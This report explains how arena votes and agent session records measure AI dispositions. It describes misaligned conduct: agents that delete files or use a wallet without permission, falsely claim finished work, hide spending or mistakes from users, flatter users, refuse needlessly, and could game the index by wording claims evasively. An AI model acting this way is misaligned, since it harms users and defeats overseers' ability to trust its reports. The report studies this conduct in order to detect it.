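| Disposition | When a prompt brings it out | What the voter sees | Likely effect on votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flattery | The user shares their own work or a mistaken belief | The praise, but often not that it is undeserved | Probably positive, but some voters dislike it |
| Refusal | The user asks for something a model might decline | The refusal | Negative on Arena |
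| Admitted uncertainty | The question is hard or has no clear answer | The doubt, but often not whether it is justified | Usually negative |
| Hidden misconduct | The model can act, or can claim to have checked something | Only the model's report | None, or positive if the false report looks good |

Refusal is the easiest of the four to study with votes, and hidden misconduct the hardest.

### How flattery gets lost in a score

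Suppose 5% of prompts contain a false belief, such as an investor's conviction that house prices never fall. A flattering model agrees with the user and wins 70% of these battles. It wins half of all the others, so its overall share of wins is

$$0.05\times0.70+0.95\times0.50=0.51$$

and its score rises by

$$400\times\log_{10}\frac{0.51}{0.49}\approx7\text{ points.}$$

After 3,000 votes, the typical error in a score is about 6 points, so this gain could easily be luck. After 10,000 votes, the error falls to about 3.5 points and the gain starts to be distinguishable from chance. But more votes would not identify its cause, because a model that wins 51% of battles on every kind of prompt without flattering users gets the same score.

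Sorting the prompts first yields much better evidence from the same votes. Of the 3,000 battles, 150 involve a false belief, and the flattering model wins 105 of them instead of the 75 expected from an even match. Those 30 extra wins are only 1.1 standard deviations above expectation in the full set, but 4.9 in the 150 relevant battles. Someone must still read the answers, because the model might have won by correcting people tactfully.

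The 70% is an assumption, and the gain also depends on the opponent. When both models agree with the investor, neither gains anything from flattery, so if every model in an arena flattered, the scores would not show it.

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found an effect that did not show in the overall vote, although it concerned a capability rather than a disposition. They entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary text arena with and without web search, and hid the citations so that voters could not tell which version had searched. In 544 battles between the two, voters chose the version with search 143 times and the version without it 156 times, and the rest were ties. On factual questions alone, voters preferred the version with search, by a margin that chance would produce only about 1% of the time.

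### Finding traits in the answers

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying the text of battles. *VibeCheck* did this for battles between Llama 3 and either GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, using 839 battles to build its method and another 839 to test it. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of battles and proposes traits on which the answers differ, such as how humorous they are.
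2. Two other AI models judge which answer shows more of each trait. Each judges every pair twice with the order reversed, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie.
3. The method discards traits on which the judges barely agree or the models barely differ.
4. One logistic regression uses the remaining traits to predict which model wrote each answer, and another uses them to predict the vote.

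The method then looks for further traits in the battles where it misidentified the model.

The traits predicted the model correctly 80% of the time and the vote 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 3 won half of these battles, so its score would have been practically the same as its opponents', even though the models wrote differently enough for a simple calculation to usually tell them apart. Equal scores are therefore poor evidence of similar dispositions.

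Llama 3's record was even overall but also varied by topic, with a win rate of 57% on writing and general conversation and 44% on science, technology and mathematics. Humour and emotional language were associated with winning in the first group and with losing in the second. Even a disposition that voters can see may therefore help a model on some topics and hurt it on others.

Methods like this are weaker at detecting differences in honesty. In a separate test, *VibeCheck* compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones, using a set where 200 people had already described the differences. It found most of the differences they had noticed, but missed that ChatGPT may make up facts. An AI judge can recognise a joke from the text alone, but needs knowledge or research to recognise an invented fact.

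### How voters treat refusals

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) studied a much larger set of votes without specifying traits in advance. It used two public Arena collections of roughly 100,000 and 140,000 battles, keeping only those in English and excluding questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding.

The method first turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to represent each difference with about four of 32 possible features. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words, and a second AI model checks the description on 300 other pairs. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how the feature is associated with winning when the answers are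 equally long. Like style control, the regression includes terms for the feature and the difference in word count, but it has no terms for the models' strengths.

The researchers obtained reliable descriptions for 22 features on Arena, of which seven clearly predicted votes. These are some of the 22:

| What the answer does | Change in win rate, in percentage points | Share of battles |
| --- | --- | --- |
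| Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| Claims it can generate images instead of admitting it can't | −3 | 9% |
| Avoids sexual or intimate content | −14 | 9% |
| Frames its answer cautiously, without committing itself | −21 | 22% |
| Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |

Refusing had the largest effect. The 31 points are the difference between refusing and facing an opponent that refuses, so if two models were otherwise equal, the one that refused would win about 34.5% of the time. A model that was the one that refused in all of those 16% of battles, and broke even in the rest, would lose about 17 rating points. The loss on the full leaderboard would probably be smaller, because requests for code and mathematics seldom lead to refusals.

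Movva and colleagues also estimated how the ranking would change if voters had preferred the refusals. They reversed the 1,000 votes in which the refusal feature was strongest and recalculated the scores. Sixteen of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. The Llama model's label in their results has a March date, so this was probably Meta's experimental version. The shifts are large partly because the researchers had removed so many other battles.

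A low score is still weak evidence that a model refuses often, since a model can lose for many other reasons. The votes also don't separate justified refusals from needless ones. Movva and colleagues read the battles where the refusal feature was strongest and found mostly proper refusals of toxic requests, with voters choosing the answer that complied. But in one of their examples, a model refused to write a comic interview with a plane-crash survivor who hints that she ate the other passengers, and some readers would call that refusal a mistake.

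The feature descriptions are also approximate. A feature described as direct answers that leave out pleasantries and commentary raises the win rate by 5 points, while one described as direct answers without commentary or small talk lowers it by 6. The two features must capture different things, but their descriptions hardly show the difference. The researchers recommend treating descriptions as a starting point and reading the battles behind them.

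### Different voters, different verdicts

Votes don't measure a model's character directly, because how well a refusal fares varies between preference datasets. Movva and colleagues found that complying with violent or illegal requests lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points in HH-RLHF, a collection of preferences that Anthropic gathered from paid annotators. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection focused on safety, fulfilling a harmful request lowered it by 34 points. The prompts and instructions differed as well as the people, so the gap can't be attributed to the judges alone. Still, the same refusal could help a model in one collection and hurt it in another.

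The evidence on flattery is similarly mixed. Reddit users favoured answers that were critical and stressed harmful consequences, a trait Movva and colleagues regard as the opposite of flattery, but annotators in Community Alignment, a collection of conversations about values, disliked it. None of the 22 features on Arena concerned agreeing with a user's mistake, so the study gives no figure to replace the 70% assumed above.

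Even a clear effect can be misleading about what people value. Community Alignment annotators chose answers that emphasised sustainability 34 points less often, although 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. In one example, someone who asked for elegant outfits for a formal event was advised to rent clothes or visit a thrift shop. Annotators probably objected to the change of subject, but their votes were counted as a dislike of sustainability.

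### Why admitted doubt is hard to judge

The 21-point penalty for cautious answers on Arena covers disclaimers, hypothetical wording and opinions attributed to others. Many such answers are evasive, so the penalty doesn't prove that voters punish honesty. A user who asks which of two films to watch, for example, has good reason to prefer a recommendation to a paragraph on how tastes differ.

A model's doubt is valuable when it falls on the answers that are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 hard questions correctly. The first expresses doubt about exactly the 30 it gets wrong. The second expresses doubt about 30 at random, so 21 of its doubtful answers are correct and 21 of its confident ones are wrong. Voters who neither know nor check the answers see 30 expressions of doubt from each model and may penalise both equally, although the first is far more useful.

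Movva and colleagues' method would not help here either. They note that embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct, which is one reason they removed questions with objective answers.

### Citations that voters do not check

A citation lets a voter check a claim only if the voter opens the source. Miroyan and colleagues collected 12,652 votes on answers that used web search between March and May 2025, and found that answers with more citations tended to win. They then had an AI system split the answers in about 800 conversations into claims and compare each claim with the page it cited.

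Citations that supported the claim had a coefficient of 0.29, while citations to irrelevant pages had one of 0.27. A one-unit increase therefore corresponds to a lead of about 50 rating points for supporting citations and about 47 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect. A model that attaches loosely related links to its claims could win almost as many votes as one that chooses its sources carefully.

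The researchers stress that these are correlations. Voters may have liked the claims and ignored the links. The AI system may also have labelled some useful pages as irrelevant, which would make the two coefficients look more similar than they are. Even so, the votes show little sign that people checked the links.

Voters in an arena for questions about scientific literature seem more careful. *SciArena* (2025) found that they favored answers with many citations less strongly and clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. People with a research question may know the literature or have more reason to look at it.

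*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), a successor to these studies, analysed SciArena's votes and a second collection, ResearchQA. In both, people preferred answers with fewer but more varied citations. In ResearchQA they also penalised answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list. Readers can notice that mismatch without leaving the page, but they have to open a source to see that it is irrelevant.

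The same problem is worse when a model claims to have done something. If it falsely reports that it ran a program's tests and all of them passed, a voter who doesn't run them will probably vote for its answer over one that truthfully states that no tests were run.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on users' approval, and it was noticeably more flattering than before. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

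OpenAI said in May that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests before the release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release specifically measured flattery, and it released the update based on the other results.

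OpenAI's ratings came from ChatGPT users, who rate one answer from a product they know. On an arena, a blunt second answer might make flattery easier to notice, or make the flattering answer more attractive. The episode therefore doesn't show how much Arena's voters reward flattery, but it does show that users can approve of a model while it is getting worse in a way they would object to. A company that relies on arena votes to approve a release takes a similar risk.

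### What votes are good for

Votes have advantages that would be hard to reproduce in a laboratory test of dispositions. The 11,650 users in Miroyan and colleagues' study came from 136 countries and wrote in about 70 languages. Only 19.3% of their prompts were simple factual questions, whereas the best-known tests of web search consist almost entirely of questions with short factual answers. In the rest, users asked for things such as recommendations, analysis and guidance, which give a model more room to flatter or hedge. Because nobody wrote these prompts to provoke a particular behaviour, they are also a better guide to how often ordinary use gives a model occasion for it.

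The person voting also knows what they wanted. An outside expert may prefer a thorough answer about hotels in Lisbon without knowing that the user needed one name and a price. When three experts checked 100 battles, they agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties. Some of the disagreement probably came from carelessness and some from information that only the user had.

Votes are also direct evidence of what people reward, which matters because developers train models on them. Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model on Arena votes and tested whether it could pick the safe answer from several options. It succeeded 8.9% of the time, well below the 25% expected from guessing. After they reversed up to 1,000 votes against refusals, it succeeded 46.2% of the time and did about as well as before on other tasks. Voters' preferences can therefore become dispositions in the next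 model, but developers have a chance to notice those preferences in the votes before training on them.

Averages can hide disagreement among voters, though. In Community Alignment, answers in paragraphs lost heavily to answers in lists, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs.

### Claims about voters and claims about models

Whether a claim concerns voters or models determines the evidence it needs:

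| Claim | What it describes | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arena voters tend to choose answers that comply over answers that refuse | Voters | Votes and the text of the answers |
| Llama 3 jokes more than GPT-4 | Models | Answers to the same prompts, without votes |
| Model A agrees with false beliefs more often than model B | Models | Prompts that contain false beliefs, and someone who knows the truth |
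| Model A is more honest because it has a higher score | Models | Votes alone cannot establish this |

Arena operators do not necessarily claim to measure more than preference. Compar:IA describes its ranking as a measure of preference, and Zilinskas and colleagues add that such rankings do not directly measure accuracy or technical ability.

Pairwise comparison can still be useful for studying dispositions if the judges are told what to look for. *EigenBench* starts with a written description of a value, such as compassion, and a set of situations chosen to bring it out. Two models respond without seeing the value, and a third judges which response fits it better without being told which model wrote which. A version of the Bradley-Terry model combines the verdicts, giving more weight to judges that score well on the value themselves. This meets the first condition by design and largely removes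 the problem of direction, because the judges are asked which answer is more compassionate rather than which one they prefer.

AI judges have biases of their own. Arena reported in September 2026 that they prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. In a small comparison with seven human volunteers, Chang and colleagues found that the models' judgements differed from the humans' about as much as the humans' differed from one another. This is encouraging but is little evidence about harder cases. Their method also assesses only what a model writes. A model can give a thoughtful answer about respecting people's property and still delete the photos, so Arena based its Alignment Index on records of agents' actions rather than votes.

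## Measuring accuracy and conduct from arena sessions

In 2026 Arena launched three rankings that use more than votes. One combines voters' preferences with the factual accuracy of the answers. Agent Arena scores AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task, on the outcomes of real jobs. The Arena Alignment Index measures how often agents overstep their instructions or misreport their work, so it could in principle detect an agent that deletes photos without asking.

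### Adding accuracy to the votes

Arena launched its factuality leaderboard on 14 July 2026, with adjusted scores for text and web search. In its launch summary, Arena doesn't explain how it checks claims or how heavily it weights accuracy, and either choice could change the ranking. It also doesn't name the models whose rankings changed.

The adjustment has to work in the opposite direction from style control. If Arena subtracted the points that accuracy earns, it would remove the credit that voters already give to accurate answers. It has to add credit instead. The simplest way, which may not be Arena's, would be

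$$R_{\text{adjusted}}=R+\lambda\,(a-\bar{a})$$

Here *a* is the percentage of a model's claims that are correct, *ā* is the average for all models, and λ is the number of points that each percentage point earns. Suppose model A leads model B by 20 points, but only 88% of A's claims are correct, compared with 93% of B's. If λ is 2, A still leads by 10 points. If λ is 6, B leads by 10. The votes can't show which value of λ is right, because voters often don't notice errors.

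Accuracy rankings also depend on whether they use the percentage or the number of correct claims. Ranking by percentage favours models that make few claims. For example, an answer with two claims, both correct, scores 100%, while one with 19 correct claims out of 20 scores 95% but may be far more useful. Ranking by the number of correct claims would instead favour models that pad their answers.

Measuring accuracy also requires a way to decide which claims are true. Miroyan and colleagues checked claims against the pages cited for them. This method finds unsupported claims but misses a false claim if the cited page contains the same error.

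Even a perfect measure of accuracy would not measure honesty, because a model with more knowledge or better search makes fewer false claims whether or not it admits doubt when it is unsure.

### How Agent Arena scores a session

In Agent Mode, Arena gives a user's task, such as listing the duplicates in an uploaded folder of photos, to a randomly chosen model. The model makes a plan and can search the web, write files and run bash commands on a computer that Arena provides. The user talks to this one model, sometimes over hundreds of turns, and never sees another model's answer.

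Arena doesn't reveal the model's name even after the user has given feedback, whereas battles end with a reveal. Users can still ask the agent who made it or recognise its style, and a long session gives them more text to judge from.

Arena opened the ranking on 4 June 2026. In one week around that time, users set 160,480 tasks, of which 17.5% were writing code, 10.8% research and 10.6% planning or brainstorming. The average session had about 16.5 tool calls, such as web searches or commands.

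Arena condenses these sessions into a few signals. It has since changed two of them and dropped a third from the overall score:

| Signal | What Arena measured in June | What it measures now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task completion | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for a task | The same |
| Praise and complaint | Whether the user praises more often than complains | The same |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepts the fix after correcting the agent | Every turn that Arena can judge, with repeated corrections weighing more |
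| Use of commands | How many further commands the agent needs to recover from its own error | How often commands fail through the agent's fault |
| Invented tools | Whether the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist | Not in the overall score |

(Arena's help page, updated on 18 November, still gives the older definitions in places.)

For each signal, Arena estimates how much better or worse sessions go with a given model than with the average model. With only the main model varying, the calculation amounts to

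$$\text{effect of model } j=\bar{Y}_j-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bar{Y}_m$$

where *Ȳ*ⱼ is the average result of the sessions that drew model *j*, and *M* is the number of models. If three models complete 70%, 60% and 50% of their tasks, their effects are +10, 0 and −10 percentage points. If a fourth model joins and completes 80%, the average rises from 60% to 65%, and the first three drop to +5, −5 and −15 without having changed.

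The overall score weights the four signals equally, so it can hide how models compare on the signal a reader cares about. On 22 November, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covered 69 models and more than a million sessions. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,487 points, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 was third with 1,329. On task completion alone, Sonnet was first with 1,346 and Fable second with 1,338. Fable's overall lead over Sonnet therefore came from the other three signals, and someone who cares only about whether users confirm that the task is done has little reason to prefer Fable.

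### Why the assignment must be random

Ordinary usage records are a poor basis for comparing models because people choose which model gets which job. Suppose model A succeeds on 80% of easy jobs and 50% of hard ones, and model B on 75% and 45%. A is better at both. But if 80% of the jobs programmers give A are hard and 80% of those they give B are easy, A's overall success rate is 56% and B's is 69%.

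Arena avoids this by drawing the model independently for every session, so over many sessions, all models get a similar mix of users and jobs. Differences in results are then due to the model, at least for the jobs people bring to Arena and the tools it supplies.

New models are harder to compare with older ones. A model that joined in November has no sessions from June, when users may have set easier tasks. Arena gives recent sessions more weight, which reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it.

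Random assignment also does not correct for differences in which users give feedback after the model has started work. Suppose two agents each do 60 of 100 tasks well. Half of the first agent's happy users and half of its unhappy users click a feedback button, which gives 30 approvals and 20 disapprovals, or 60% approval. Half of the second agent's happy users also click, but only a quarter of its unhappy users do, because many leave without responding. That gives 30 approvals and 10 disapprovals, or 75% approval. The second agent's rate is higher only because fewer of its unhappy users gave feedback.

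Arena's original steerability signal had a related flaw. It covered only turns where the user had corrected the agent. An agent that needed correction on 10 problems and fixed 6 of them scored 60%, while one that needed correction on 40 and fixed 32 scored 80%, although the second left twice as many unsolved. Arena revised this signal on 30 September. The original signal for commands likewise ignored sessions without errors, so an agent got no credit for avoiding errors until Arena changed the signal on 12 October. Both revisions make comparisons fairer, because a model's own mistakes no longer determine which sessions count.

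Arena may also switch models mid-session if a reply is likely to fail and leave the session broken. Crediting the whole session to the original model would reward it for its replacement's work, while dropping the session would omit one of the original model's worst failures. It is safest to count the switch as a failure of the original model, but Arena doesn't explain on its help page how it handles these sessions.

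Users can also get around the random draw, because each new chat gets a new one. Someone who wants Claude could restart until the replies read like Claude's, then stay and approve the work. This would affect clicks and praise much more than failed commands, which don't depend on the user's opinion.

### The Arena Alignment Index

While preparing Agent Arena, Arena noticed that agents sometimes left part of a job undone and presented the result as complete. It called this "bluffing". On 8 October 2026 it launched the Alignment Index, which compares 27 models on about 90,000 sessions and counts this and two other failures:

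| Failure | Arena's definition | Example with the photos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised action | The agent goes beyond the user's request or permissions | It deletes the duplicates when the user asked for a list |
| False attribution | The agent attributes something to the user that the evidence contradicts | It writes that it deleted them "as you asked" |
| Deceptive completion | The agent claims to have finished when it hasn't | It reports checking every folder after opening one |

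Arena's definition of false attribution covers only what the agent attributes to the user, so a made-up citation in a research report does not seem to count. UA.News describes the term differently, as wrongly attributing facts or statements to other sources.

Arena named GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models and reported that newer generations did better. Even leading models deleted files without permission and reported checks they had not run. According to UA.News, several OpenAI models led a preliminary ranking, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

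Arena gives no failure rates or confidence intervals in its launch summary or on its help page. It also doesn't explain in either place who or what labels the sessions, how often the labels are wrong, or how it weighs the three failures against one another. Readers need all of this to judge how much a model's rank means.

Which of two models ranks higher can depend on how much weight each kind of failure gets. Suppose model X acts without permission in 2% of sessions and falsely claims completion in 8%, while model Y does so in 4% and 2%. If both failures count the same, Y is better, with a total of 6 against 10. If an unauthorised action counts five times as much, X is better, with 18 against 22. Someone who gives an agent access to a company's files may well prefer the heavier weight on unauthorised actions, while someone who uses it for homework may well prefer equal weights.

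The choice of weights matters less if models that avoid one kind of failure usually avoid the others. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scripted scenarios covering 37 behaviours and found that a single general factor explained much of the variation between models, which gives some support to a combined score. Publishing the three rates separately, however, would let readers apply their own weights. Princeton's *Methodology* for its agent reliability scores keeps safety out of the overall average because safety is a different sort of quality. Arena also lists alignment apart from its main agent ranking, but its alignment index still combines three quite different failures.

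Sampling error also limits how finely models can be compared. Ninety thousand sessions split among 27 models is about 3,300 each. If a model fails in 2% of its sessions, the 95% interval for its failure rate runs from about 1.5% to 2.5%. Two models with true rates of 2.0% and 2.4% would be very hard to tell apart, and there could be several such pairs among the 27.

### Errors and favouritism in machine judges

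An AI judge probably does much of the labelling, because reading 90,000 long sessions by hand would take so much work. Arena already uses an AI judge to decide whether a failed command was the agent's fault. That judge replaced simple rules that had flagged correct tests and empty searches as failures and missed some real errors.

Even a fairly accurate judge can distort the results when failures are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of false claims of completion and wrongly flags 2% of honest sessions. A model that makes false claims in 2% of sessions gets flagged in 3.8%, and one that makes them in 1% gets flagged in 2.9%. The first model fails twice as often but appears only about 30% worse, and most of the flags against both are mistakes.

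Favouritism is a more serious problem because it can change how models rank. Arena estimates that AI judges choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose those answers. If people chose a model's answer in 30% of comparisons, that model would choose it in 51% when acting as judge.

Bias may not explain all of that gap. A judge may notice a real strength that people miss. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, point out that stronger models might prefer their own answers because those answers are better. Earlier studies struggled to settle this because they relied mainly on subjective tasks. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, developed a statistical method to separate bias from real differences in quality. They also warn against assuming that people and AI judges use a rating scale the same way.

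Arena's 70% figure concerns which answer a judge prefers, and spotting a deleted file is more factual. Favouritism could still affect the verdict where the judge has to interpret a request. If a user writes "clean up this folder", a lenient judge may read that as permission to delete. Suppose two models both overstep in 2% of sessions, and the judge misses 10% of the cases from one model but 30% from the other, which belongs to the judge's own family. The recorded rates are then 1.8% and 1.4%, enough to separate two equal models in a close ranking.

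Arena could remove the most direct form of favouritism by using AI judges from several companies and never having a judge label models from its own family. It could also have people relabel a random sample and publish the error rate for each model. *Pressure Reveals Character* validated its AI scores against human judges, so this kind of check is practical.

### From recorded failures to dispositions

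Session records can capture misconduct that votes miss. The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* recounts that in June 2026 an OpenAI research model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family used someone else's cryptocurrency wallet, which held only test money, without permission. The model left the spending out of its final summary, and OpenAI discovered it nearly three months later in a review of past activity. A user reading that summary might have clicked "approve". The record contained both the transaction and the model's reasoning about whether using the wallet was ethical.

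The record helps less when a failure leaves no clear trace. If an agent claims to have studied a 200-page contract, the record can show that it opened the file, but not that it took the contents into account. Agents can also mislead whoever reads their reports. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol had put instructions into task summaries to conceal its mistakes from users. Such summaries could also mislead an AI judge that doesn't check them against the agent's actions.

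A recorded failure may also be an accident. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on several cases in which GPT-5.6 deleted users' files, mostly when users had given the model full access without protections. The model tried to redefine a setting that holds the location of the user's main folder, and then deleted the folder by mistake. By Arena's definition this would be an unauthorised action, and the user loses the files whether or not the model meant to delete them. But it shows carelessness with one command more than a tendency to ignore instructions, so it is weak evidence of whether the model would, for example, send an email without permission. Sottiaux's account is the company's own explanation of its product's failure.

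How often a model fails depends heavily on the setting. Transluce, an AI research group, used AI judges to review 8,600 real coding sessions for *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. Agents seriously overstated their success in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public collection, compared with 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own work. The users, the tasks and possibly the models differed, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these factors. Arena assigns models at random, which should make comparisons between its models fairer than this one, but a 2% failure rate on Arena could still be far above or below the rate at a particular company.

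The worst acts may be too rare for any index of this size. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, after finding that Claude had affected outside parties during cybersecurity tests. It found the four incidents it already knew about and no others as serious. That is one in 120 million, although the average means little because all four happened in tests built by the same partner. (Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler scan had flagged, so the concern about self-preference applies here as well.)

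If a model shows no serious misconduct in 3,300 Arena sessions, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,100 sessions, at the 95% upper confidence limit. At that rate, a company running a million sessions a year could expect around 900 cases.

Staged tests can create many more opportunities for serious misconduct than real sessions do. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models that sabotaged code or assisted fraud in high-stakes scenarios. But a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Real sessions avoid most of that problem, so good results in both give better grounds for trust than good results in only one.

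### Private variants and tuning

The Alignment Index doesn't use votes, but a company could still gain by testing several variants and choosing the best. Arena's coding ranking for agents marks two Gemini 4 models as preliminary, so private testing may well include agents. Suppose a company tests ten variants in 1,000 sessions each, and all ten have a true failure rate of 2%. Each measured rate has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, so the best of the ten will show a rate of about 1.3%, and the company will appear to have cut failures by a third through luck alone. Measuring the chosen variant again in new sessions would remove this advantage, as new votes do for an arena score.

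Training could produce a more lasting gain. An agent that learns to ask before deleting anything will act without permission less often, which is what users should want. One that asks before every small step will also do well on the index, but it will waste users' time and may complete fewer tasks and receive less praise. A less welcome shortcut would be to train the agent to write "I've made the changes" instead of "the task is complete", because a judge looking for false claims of completion might then miss unfinished work. Developers could find such shortcuts more easily if Arena gave them agent sessions from private tests, as LMArena did with conversations.

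There is no known independent replication or detailed criticism of the Alignment Index. Transluce's study covers similar behaviour but doesn't test Arena's labels. Outsiders would need the session records to test them, and those records can contain users' private files and code. Rather than release the records, Arena could let a few researchers label a random sample under a confidentiality agreement and publish how often their labels match its own. Since Arena sells evaluations to companies it ranks, it would also help if the researchers chose the sample themselves.
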